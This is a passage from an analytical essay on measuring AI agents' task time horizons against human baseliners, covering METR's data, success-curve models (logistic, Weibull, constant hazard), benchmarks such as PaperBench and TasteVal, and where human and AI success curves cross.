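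The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, mainly because AI horizons have grown so much. They doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes. If counting failures raised o3's horizon by 47% and left GPT-2's unchanged, it would add a little over half a doubling and shorten the average doubling time by about 5%.

Over shorter periods, the same error matters more. In its January note, METR credits its employee Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR has consistently misjudged their lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

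The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the people who attempted the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the one-hour tasks. The average baseliner would then need 16 hours for the long tasks. METR would understate the horizons of recent models much more than those of older ones, so AI progress would have been faster than the published trend. Records of who attempted which task would help check this, because an analyst could compare people's speeds on tasks they had in common.

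## Giving people more or fewer hours for the same task

METR's human success rates come from tasks of many different lengths, nearly all with a time budget of up to eight hours. An experimenter could instead keep the task fixed and vary the budget, giving some people 2 hours, others 8 and others 32. The results would show how much extra time improves performance on that task, whereas a success curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones.

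In an ideal case the two designs would agree. Suppose nobody quits, everyone would eventually finish, and completion times are log-normal. For a task of length $t$ and a budget of $x$ hours, the success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln x - \ln t}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of people's times on a logarithmic scale, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Only the ratio of $x$ to $t$ matters, so doubling the time budget $x$ has the same effect as halving the task length $t$. The chance of success is 50% when $x = t$, so a person with $x$ hours has an $x$-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues describe this as one natural reading of the measure.

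With the 2.3-fold spread that ErnestScribbler found in METR's data, people attempting a four-hour task would succeed 20% of the time with a two-hour budget, 50% with four hours and 80% with eight. On a 1.5-hour task with an eight-hour budget, they would succeed 98% of the time. METR's baseliners succeeded about 50% of the time, so at least one of the assumptions is badly wrong for them.

Giving people different time budgets for the same tasks would help show why they fail. If they were running out of time, a longer budget would raise their success rate. If they were quitting after an hour, or didn't know enough, it would make little difference. The studies closest to this experiment record a score that rises as the work improves, and they follow the same attempts over time instead of assigning people different budgets.

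### How expert scores rise with time

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, suits this kind of measurement because its seven tasks are open-ended. Two score the logarithm of a program's running time, so cutting it from 100 seconds to 50 improves the score as much as cutting it from 50 to 25. Another counts how many of 175 programming problems an AI system solves after the person has improved its prompts and surrounding software. These scores can show how good a result is at any point in an attempt, unlike the passes and failures in METR's horizon data.

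*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents in RE-Bench did better than people early on but fell behind when both had longer. Its own experiment, run at OpenAI, showed the same pattern.

In PaperBench, a person or an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and must reproduce its results, writing all the code from scratch. A grading rubric, developed with one of the paper's authors, divides the work into many small requirements, and the score is the weighted share of them that the submission meets. For the human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time over four weeks, so their total hours are weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

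The AI agent in this comparison used o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. It led in the first hours, but its score mostly stopped rising after one hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. At 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the papers, and o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. The human attempt at the fourth paper ended at 24 hours.

Even after 48 hours, nobody was close to finishing. The best attempts earned 72% of the credit for writing code but only 9% for matching the papers' results. If passing had required a complete replication, the human success rate would have been zero at every time budget. The experiment therefore shows progress well but doesn't give a human time horizon.

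The comparison favored people in several ways. Starace and colleagues compared the best of three human attempts with o1's typical result. If scores vary by about 10 points between people, the best of three will be about 8 points above the average. Participants could also use AI assistants, and they worked on papers they felt confident about replicating. But the 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended overnight, so people worked for less than 48 hours.

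A person's score three hours into a long attempt probably understates what they could do with a three-hour time limit. The early human scores rose slowly, perhaps because people were still reading the paper, and someone with only three hours would presumably read less and start coding sooner.

### Results from 2026

Newer models no longer fall behind people so predictably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes results from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 generally did better on optimization problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but their pass rates on complex debugging problems were still low.

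*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most detailed recent human comparison. It is a benchmark of how well researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. The person or model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU) or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

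Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by measuring how much GPU time each needed to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If the expert needed 40 GPU hours and the model needed 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best expert attempt on each task. o1's multiplier was 0.07, so the expert needed only about three GPU hours to match what o1 achieved with 40.

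These hours measure machine time, though. An expert could think for a day between experiments without using any of the 40 GPU hours. The average human attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, which allows for at most 77 hours of paid work. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282. The multiplier shows that Opus 5.5 needs less computing for its experiments than the experts do, but we can't convert it into human working hours.

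How much AI agents gain from extra time still depends on the task. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark based on real AI research, agents made most of their gains early and typically leveled off after about nine hours. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for other models. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score on the same 24 tasks rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let it try out its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty. Its score rose most on the group of tasks where it had done worst, so the ranking of its strengths and weaknesses also depended on the time limit.

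Comparing people and AI at a single time budget can therefore mislead in either direction. A one-hour comparison on PaperBench would have made o1 look better than machine-learning PhDs, and a 45-minute comparison on AutoDataBench would have made Kimi K3 look much weaker than it was.

### Ngo's definition needs no human horizon

Ngo's 2023 essay, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, turns this kind of comparison into a general definition. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts who have time $t$, on most cognitive tasks. For example, a one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognizing objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at taking exams or diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system.

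To check whether a system is an eight-hour AGI, a tester would give experts eight hours on each of a wide range of tasks and compare their results with the system's. Suppose five experts score 20, 30, 35, 50 and 60 on a task where a full solution is worth 100. A system that scores 55 beats four of the five, even though nobody has solved the task. The tester can make this comparison without a human success rate, a slope or a task length. The tester chooses the time limit $t$, so if the experts were twice as good, the system would face a higher standard but $t$ would still be eight hours.

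In a reply to a comment on the essay, Ngo explains that he is comparing what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited amount. PaperBench was stricter on the AI in this respect, since it measured both sides by the hour. But it covered only four papers, while Ngo's definition requires the AI to beat people on most cognitive tasks.

A harder problem is deciding when to start timing a task. One commenter pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions he had developed over many years. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to test an AI on exactly what an expert has been studying. He would count a month of new research as a one-month task, including the time spent learning.

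Experiments rarely follow that rule strictly. TasteVal's experts already had directly relevant research experience, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before timing began. Someone new to the subject might need weeks to reach the same point. Two people described as "an expert with eight hours" can therefore have done very different amounts of learning, as with METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code.

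### The human line on METR's cost chart

A chart on METR's page about GPT-5 plots time horizon against the cost of the work. The AI curves rise and then flatten as the agents use more tokens, but the human line keeps rising and is almost straight. This seems to show that people gain steadily from more time, while the gains for AI agents level off.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), explains that the straight line is unsurprising, because human performance defines the vertical axis. An eight-hour task is one that takes a person eight hours, so it costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. If $C$ is the cost, $w$ the hourly wage and $t$ the task length, then

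$$C = wt, \qquad \log t = \log C - \log w$$

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so this is a straight line with a slope of 1. A higher wage moves the line to the right without changing its slope. At $120 an hour, the lowest human rate that Ord reads from the chart, a one-hour task costs $120 and an eight-hour task costs $960.

The line would look different if it included the cost of failures. Suppose people succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Each success would then cost about $133 for a one-hour task and $2,133 for an eight-hour task. The cost would rise 16 times while the task length rose eight times, so the line would be less steep. The chart leaves this effect out because it shows the best human performance on each task.

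Points farther right on the human line represent longer tasks. Unlike PaperBench, the line doesn't follow people as they spend more hours on the same problem, so it can't show whether their progress would slow down as the AI agents' does. The flattening of the AI curves is a real result, because their height depends on how often the agents succeed.

### Four people for eight hours, or one person for 32

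Each human attempt at RE-Bench lasts eight hours, so a score for 32 hours of human work has to combine several attempts, for instance by taking the best of four. How well that approximates one person working for 32 hours depends on the task.

The ideal model from the start of this section gives a rough idea of the difference. With the same 2.3-fold spread, and assuming the four people work independently, the chances of at least one success are:

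| Task length | One person, 8 hours | Best of four people, 8 hours each | One person, 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 94% | 95% |
| 20 hours | 14% | 44% | 71% |
| 60 hours | 1% | 3% | 23% |

For an eight-hour task, one person working for 32 hours is about as likely to succeed as four people working separately for eight hours each. For a 60-hour task, the single long attempt is about seven times as likely to succeed, because four people who start from scratch repeat one another's early work. Pooling scores from short attempts could therefore seriously understate what people can do on long projects.

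They could also overstate it. If only 40% of experts have the knowledge a task requires, one person has at most a 40% chance of completing it however long they work, while a group of four has an 87% chance of including somebody who can do it. Taking the best of four also assumes that somebody can tell which result is best, which is easy when a program calculates the score but much harder with a research plan.

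Jaffe and Sherburn make a similar distinction about computing. A longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while more machines only allow more experiments in each round. Ngo also separates working time from the number of people. His "(t,n)-AGI" has to beat any group of $n$ people who work together for time $t$, so four people with eight hours each and one person with 32 hours are different standards.

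People who share their progress can avoid repeating much of each other's work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, each record is a new version of the training code that beats the previous best time. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

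Progress became more expensive. In July, METR (2026) estimated that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the total human effort at $250,000. Getting from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes takes about 343 successive cuts of 1%, so if that total covers all of them, the average cut cost about $730.

METR used the contest to illustrate an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent on the same task. Individual models had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder, but the newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike a time horizon, this measure accounts for how quickly people's returns diminish, and it doesn't need a pass mark. But it applies to one problem at a time, and a budget of a few thousand dollars on NanoGPT doesn't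 translate into a task length at which people would succeed half the time.

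## How steeply human success falls as tasks get longer

METR's baseliners had a time horizon of roughly 1.5 hours, the task length at which they succeeded about half the time. Their success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. On METR's fitted curve, people complete about four-fifths of 8-minute tasks and about a fifth of 16-hour tasks. Researchers have fitted three kinds of curve to these results, and each implies something different about how people fail.

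### The logistic curve

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38 to 0.39 for METR's human curve. With a slope of 0.38, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 32%. METR's fitted slope for GPT-5 is 0.58, which cuts the odds by about 44% per doubling. That slope is slightly steeper than the one estimated earlier from GPT-5's two horizons.

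A 16-hour task is 960 minutes, or 3.29 doublings longer than 98 minutes. The formula then gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = -0.38 \times 3.29 = -1.25, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.25}} \approx 22\%$$

People's 80% horizon is about 8 minutes, which is 1.386/0.38 = 3.65 doublings, or about 12 times, shorter than their 50% horizon. For the models in the 2025 study, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter.

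For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives a success rate of about 7%. The post reports 3% for a one-month task, which is the curve's value for a calendar month of 720 hours, including nights and weekends. Task lengths count only working time, so 7% is the better figure.

Neither figure was measured, because METR paid people for at most eight hours per task. Even if everyone could eventually finish, with the 2.3-fold spread in completion times used earlier, an eight-hour limit would hold the success rate to about 20% on 16-hour tasks and 5% on 32-hour tasks, and would make a month-long task practically impossible. The logistic curve gives 16% at 32 hours. For long tasks, the curve can only describe people with much more time than METR's baseliners had, and the data include no such people.

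It is also unclear what a month-long task on this curve would be like. The same post points out that METR's tasks get harder as well as longer, so a month-long task might be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a month of ordinary engineering.

METR's fitting method may have made the human slope too shallow. Until March 2026, the method included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the penalty as a mistake. The human fit dates from 2025 and used the same method as the AI fits, so it probably has the same fault.

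The logistic curve is also sensitive to careless errors on very easy tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the fitted curve became much steeper. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

People made careless errors too. If their success rate had fallen as steeply as GPT-5's, with the human horizon still at 98 minutes, they should have failed about 0.3% of five-second tasks, or roughly one of METR's 249 short runs, but they failed 13. If METR's human fit includes those runs, as its AI fits do, these failures helped determine the predicted human success rate on day-long tasks.

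### A constant hazard rate

The simplest alternative treats failure like radioactive decay. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays the same throughout, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate and $h$ is the 50% horizon, which in this model is a half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the model for METR's AI results. It would hold if a task were a long series of steps, each with the same small chance of a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. An agent that had worked for six hours without such a mistake would be as likely to make one in the seventh hour as it was in the first. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, since the agent would face the same risk twice.

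Ord found that an exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard rate, fitted the AI results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. It did not fit the human results, because people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts.

Observed human success on long tasks exceeds the prediction from a constant half-life by more than Ord's figures suggest. Starting from a half-life of 1.5 hours, he predicts success rates of 25% at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12 hours. The last two are wrong because they halve the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it. Six hours is four half-lives, which gives 6.25%, and 12 hours is eight, which gives 0.4%. Ord reads the observed human rate at 12 hours as still above 20%, which is about 50 times the correct prediction, compared with about three times his.

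A longer half-life doesn't solve the problem. A 20% success rate at 12 hours would require a half-life of about 5.2 hours, which would also imply 80% success on 98-minute tasks instead of 50%.

### A hazard rate that can change

The Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, adds one parameter to the exponential:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard rate is proportional to $t^{\,k-1}$, so the shape parameter $k$ determines how it changes over time. When $k$ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. When $k$ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. When $k$ is below 1, the rate falls, so an attempt becomes less likely to fail at any given moment the longer it has survived.

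In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data for people and models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a shape parameter of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Taken literally, a shape parameter of 0.37 means that a person's risk of failing per minute is less than a quarter as high an hour into a task as it was at six minutes. Most failures would happen near the start, and people who got past that stage would usually finish.

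The three curves are easiest to compare if they all pass through 50% at 98 minutes:

| Task length | Logistic, slope 0.38 | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 98% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 65% | 56% |
| 3 hours | 42% | 28% | 42% |
| 6 hours | 33% | 8% | 33% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 0.1% | 20% |
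| 167 hours | 7% | practically 0% | 2% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same between one hour and 16 hours. The logistic curve also implies a falling hazard rate (the risk of failure per minute) whenever its slope is below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. With the human parameters, this risk is about 1.2% per minute at ten minutes, 0.3% at 98 minutes and 0.08% at eight hours.

The curves differ mainly where there is little or no evidence. People's 95% success rate on tasks under a minute is closer to the Weibull prediction, but a few misread questions could explain the difference. The 99% horizon is about 1.3 seconds on the logistic curve and 0.06 seconds on the Weibull, both too short to read a question.

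Hamilton's work changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as an exponential.

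Ord puts the typical model's shape at about 0.6, the bottom of the range that Zhao quotes. Even at 0.6, an agent with the same 98-minute horizon as people would complete 89% of five-minute tasks and 7% of 16-hour tasks, while people would complete 79% and 20%. As Ord notes, a lower shape means more success on very long tasks but less on very short ones, so it is not simply better.

It does suggest that people differ from models in more than general skill. Ord points out that if an agent became half as likely to fail at every stage, its horizons at all success rates would double. The ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons would therefore stay the same, whatever the shape of the curve. People's ratio is so different from the models' that no uniform improvement in the models would reproduce the human curve.

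The data don't settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leans towards the Weibull, which he considers more plausible before looking at the data. METR tested both on AI results by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. The two did about equally well, but a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best. Nobody has published a similar test on human results, which are much sparser.

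### Mixing people of different skill

The failure rate across a group of people can fall as they work even if nobody's own risk falls. This is a familiar source of error in medical statistics. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) gives the example of a population in which half the people carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Each half has a constant risk of death, but the high-risk people die sooner, so the survivors are increasingly low-risk and the population's death rate falls.

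When Ord first noticed the shape of the human curve, he suggested that METR's data might have the same problem, because they combine people of different ability. Suppose half of the baseliners have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours, and that both groups attempt tasks of every length:

| Task length | 30-minute group | 10-hour group | Everyone | METR's logistic curve |
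|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 93% | 59% | 57% |
| 98 minutes | 10% | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 2% | 81% | 41% | 42% |
| 6 hours | 0.02% | 66% | 33% | 33% |
| 12 hours | practically 0% | 44% | 22% | 25% |

The combined results are close to METR's curve, even though everyone in the example has a constant hazard rate. On tasks of three hours or more, nearly all the successes come from the stronger group. The example shows that the human curve gives no reason to think that a typical person's hazard rate falls as they work. It doesn't prove that METR's baseliners fall into two such groups, because the half-lives were chosen to match the curve and the match is only good up to about 12 hours.

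A twentyfold difference in half-life sounds extreme for professionals with similar experience, but it is more believable if the weaker group is people working outside their own fields, such as a web developer attempting a cryptography task. The same person could then be in the stronger group on one task and the weaker group on another.

Mixed skill can't explain the AI results in the same way, because METR fits a separate curve to each agent. The agents' curves still have shape parameters below 1, so either their risk of failure really falls as a task goes on or something else is flattening the curves.

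### Mixing tasks of different difficulty

Ord also noted in 2025 that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some three-hour tasks are routine and others depend on one obscure idea, averaging them flattens the success curve, just as averaging strong and weak people does.

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI models separately from its length, and found that a sizable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times as long. People may find different tasks hard than AI models do, but human difficulty is unlikely to follow length exactly.

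Zhao proved that this problem affects every logistic curve with a slope of 0.693 or less, which includes the human one. Any such curve could come from tasks whose hazard rates are constant but differ from task to task, or equally from tasks on which the risk rises as the work goes on. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but varying hazard rates and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the shape parameter was 0.53, which looks like a strongly falling hazard. Demographers have the same problem with death rates. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) notes that survival figures for a whole population can't be used to distinguish a mixture of risks from individual risks that decline with age.

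Horizon data also don't directly measure a hazard rate, which is the risk of failure over time within one attempt, because METR's curve compares different tasks. To infer a hazard rate from the curve, we have to assume that the first three hours of a 12-hour task carry the same risk as a complete three-hour task. That is doubtful, since someone three hours into a 12-hour task may still be reading the code.

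Repeated attempts at the same task can provide some of the missing information. If each task has a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours of work at the same risk of failure. If agents succeed twice at the shorter task more often than they succeed once at the longer one, this suggests that the hazard rises during the task, while the opposite result suggests that it falls.

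Zhao applied this test to METR's AI runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the original suite, the results suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. The evidence was weaker in the expanded suite, where none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise on tasks with measured human times. The test also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, such as that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length. Still, the results undercut Ord and Hamilton's reading of the AI curves, and the same objection applies to the human curve.

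The human curve combines results from different people and different tasks, while an AI agent's curve combines results only from different tasks. We should therefore expect the human curve to be flatter even if each person's risk follows the same pattern as a model's. This would explain at least part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

Errors in the measured task lengths also flatten the curves, because they put some tasks at the wrong place on the scale. METR estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed the individual times in a comment on Moss's post, found more extreme values than expected under a log-normal distribution. But METR's rough correction for this noise raises AI models' 80% horizons by only about 20%, though METR couldn't rule out any increase from zero to 50%. A similar correction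 for people would raise their 80% horizon from 8 minutes to about 10, so this noise probably explains little of the flatness.

### Repairing errors

Ord also suggested in 2025 that people are better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. This is probably the most appealing explanation, but correcting mistakes doesn't by itself produce the right shape for the curve of human success against task length.

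Suppose a person makes a mistake in 2% of steps, and any mistake they don't repair causes the task to fail. If they repair none, they complete 13% of 100-step tasks and 2% of 200-step tasks. If they catch and repair three-quarters of their mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired one falls to 0.5% per step, and their success rates rise to 61% and 37%. The hazard rate is lower but still constant, so doubling the length of a task still squares the success rate.

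*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a slightly more detailed model, in which an agent is on track, is working with an uncorrected error, or has failed because of one. How long an agent survives depends mainly on how quickly it detects and repairs errors. An agent that starts on track can't fail immediately in this model, so its hazard rate starts at zero, rises and then levels off, while the human curve seems to imply the opposite.

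Repair would make the hazard fall only if people got better at fixing mistakes during a task. They might, since an engineer who has spent five hours on a program knows it better than at the start and may have written tests that catch new mistakes. METR's curve is not direct evidence of this learning, and studies of human error outside AI testing are a better place to look for it.

### Early quitting and uneven assignment

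Quitting could produce the observed shape without any learning. If half of the baseliners left within the first hour of any long task, and those who stayed had a half-life of 12 hours, success rates would be 42% at 3 hours, 35% at 6 hours and 25% at 12 hours, again very close to METR's curve. The hazard rate would really fall during each task in this case, but only because the people inclined to quit had already left.

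Early quitting explains the shallow slope only if people quit medium and long tasks at similar rates, because the curve gets steeper if a larger share of people quit longer tasks. But METR's pay scheme gave people more reason to quit when they expected a task to take longer.

Success rates on long tasks would also look too high if METR gave those tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler suspects. If each person has a constant hazard rate, this explains the whole curve only if the people who attempted 12-hour tasks had a half-life of 6 hours and those who attempted 98-minute tasks had a half-life of 98 minutes. That nearly fourfold difference seems too large to come from assignment alone, but a smaller difference could contribute alongside the other causes.

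The mixture of tasks is the best-supported explanation, because tasks of equal length demonstrably vary in difficulty and the curves for individual AI agents are flattened too. Differences in skill between people very likely contribute. The evidence that an individual's risk of failing falls during a task is much weaker, since the curve would look much the same if that risk didn't fall.

### Data that would separate the explanations

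Comparing pairs of attempts at the same task could test some of this. People succeed half the time on 98-minute tasks. If the flat curve comes entirely from differences between tasks, each with a constant hazard rate, two people who attempt the same 98-minute task should both succeed about 41% of the time, which is the logistic curve's value at twice that length. If tasks of equal length are equally hard, both should succeed 25% of the time.

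The same comparison works for one person on two different tasks. In the two-group example, a randomly chosen person would succeed at both 98-minute tasks about 40% of the time, because someone who succeeds at the first is probably in the stronger group. If people didn't differ in skill, the figure would again be 25%. A result near 25% on both tests would be evidence that the hazard rate really falls, or that people commonly fail near the start.

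METR already has data from about four attempts at a typical task, and Korenblit says the times of individual runs are public. The test on one person's attempts also requires records of who attempted which task. Randomly assigning people to tasks would be better, since it would remove the suspicion that stronger people got the harder tasks.

Knowing when people stopped would help identify quitting, but it wouldn't reliably show when their work went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which errors typically began early but showed symptoms late. Similarly, a person who submits a faulty program after seven hours may have made the decisive mistake in the first hour. Reviewers could look for that mistake in METR's screen recordings.

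To measure how the risk of failure changes within a task, METR would need the same work at several lengths. Zhao proposes this for AI agents, with repeated runs on shorter tasks that are the opening parts of longer ones. For people, METR could divide a 16-hour project into stages with a checkable result after 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and pay baseliners well enough to stay to the end. The share who fail each stage, among those who passed the one before, would give the human hazard rate directly. Planting the same error in everyone's code after four hours would show how often people find and repair it.

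## Where human and AI success curves cross

The human success curve is flatter than those of most AI models. A time horizon only marks the task length at which a success curve passes 50%, so a model can have a longer horizon than people and still do worse than they do on long tasks.

By horizons alone, models overtook METR's human baseliners, whose horizon was 98 minutes, in mid-2025. METR's estimates at the time, as tdo relayed them, were 92 minutes for o3, 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. If o3's horizon was instead about 110 minutes, as the 2025 study estimated, models overtook the baseliners in April rather than July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 289 minutes, about three times the human one. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is seven times the human horizon, and the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6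 Astra is about 25 times.

Models were also ahead at 80% reliability, where people's horizon was about 8 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5. But on the longest tasks in the suite, METR's curves still showed people ahead of GPT-5.

### The longest task on which a model still beats people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes rating a model by the longest task at which it is still more reliable than people. This is the task length where the human and AI success curves cross.

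To match people at every task length, a model only needs a success rate that declines as slowly as theirs. Completing half of the tasks at every length would require a flat success curve, which people don't have.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a short post with a similar idea about crossing curves. The two proposals may not be independent, because the other proposal's author had earlier sent a draft to Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

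The crossing point follows from the formula for a success curve. Let $m$ stand for the model and $p$ for people. Where the curves cross, both have the same log-odds of success:

$$b_m(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t) = b_p(\log_2 h_p - \log_2 t)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $t$ gives

$$\log_2 t = \frac{b_m \log_2 h_m - b_p \log_2 h_p}{b_m - b_p}$$

For GPT-5 (137 minutes, slope 0.58) and people (98 minutes, slope 0.38), the crossing point is

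$$\log_2 t = \frac{0.58 \times 7.10 - 0.38 \times 6.61}{0.58 - 0.38} \approx 8.0$$

The success curves for GPT-5 and METR's human baseliners cross at a task length of about 260 minutes. The post's unrounded inputs give 269 minutes, or roughly 4.5 hours. GPT-5 and the baseliners each complete about 36% of tasks of that length. GPT-5 does better than people on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

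This comparison has one advantage over a plain horizon. If every task actually took people 1.5 times as long as its label, both horizons and the crossing point would increase by the same factor, but GPT-5 would still lead on the same tasks.

### 444 billion minutes

METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the analysis was nearly finished. Until then, the highest crossing point was 440 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5's was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

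Opus 4.5's horizon was only about twice as long as GPT-5's, but its slope fell to 0.40, almost the same as the human slope. The Opus 4.5 and human curves are therefore nearly parallel and cross only at a task length of 444 billion minutes, where both predict a success rate of about 1 in 200,000. The author warns against reading much into the crossing point.

Even rounding changes it a great deal. With a horizon of 289 minutes and a slope of 0.40, against 98 minutes and 0.38 for people, the formula gives about 240 billion minutes. The next table keeps both horizons and the human slope fixed and changes only the model's slope:

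| Slope of the model's curve | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.58 (GPT-5's slope) | 38 hours |
| 0.50 | 148 hours, a little under a working month |
| 0.45 | about 10 working months |
| 0.41 | 257 million minutes, or about 2,100 working years |
| 0.40 | 240 billion minutes, or about 2 million working years |
| 0.38 | none, because the curves are parallel |

If the model's slope were 0.37, the curves would cross at a tiny fraction of a second, and the model would outperform people on all longer tasks. The formula would then give the shortest task on which the model outperforms people instead of the longest.

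The crossing point is also sensitive to errors in the horizon $h_m$, because it is proportional to $h_m$ raised to the power $b_m/(b_m - b_p)$. That power is 2.9 for GPT-5 and 20 for Opus 4.5, so a 10% longer horizon for Opus 4.5 would make its crossing point almost seven times as long.

Careless errors on very easy tasks may also have made Opus 4.5's curve too flat. In its March note, METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic fit lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Opus 4.5's horizons changed by those maximum amounts, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, and its curve would cross the human one at about six hours. The human curve probably needs a similar correction, which would move the crossing point again.

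The human data are an even bigger source of uncertainty. The author tried a hypothetical stronger group of people who complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, with the same success rate on one-minute tasks. Opus 4.5's crossing point dropped from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 billion, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 billion.

The success rates themselves are much more stable than the crossing points:

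| Task length | People, on METR's curve | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, if they complete half of 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 beats METR's baseliners by about 9 to 15 percentage points at each of these lengths. It trails the stronger group by 5 points at 98 minutes and 17 points at 16 hours. These differences are easier to interpret than the change from 444 billion minutes to 36, and a report on human and AI performance would do better to give them.

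### A forecast for September 2026

In an estimate made before Opus 4.5 was added, the crossing point was doubling every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon was doubling every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, the crossing point would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach one month in November 2030.

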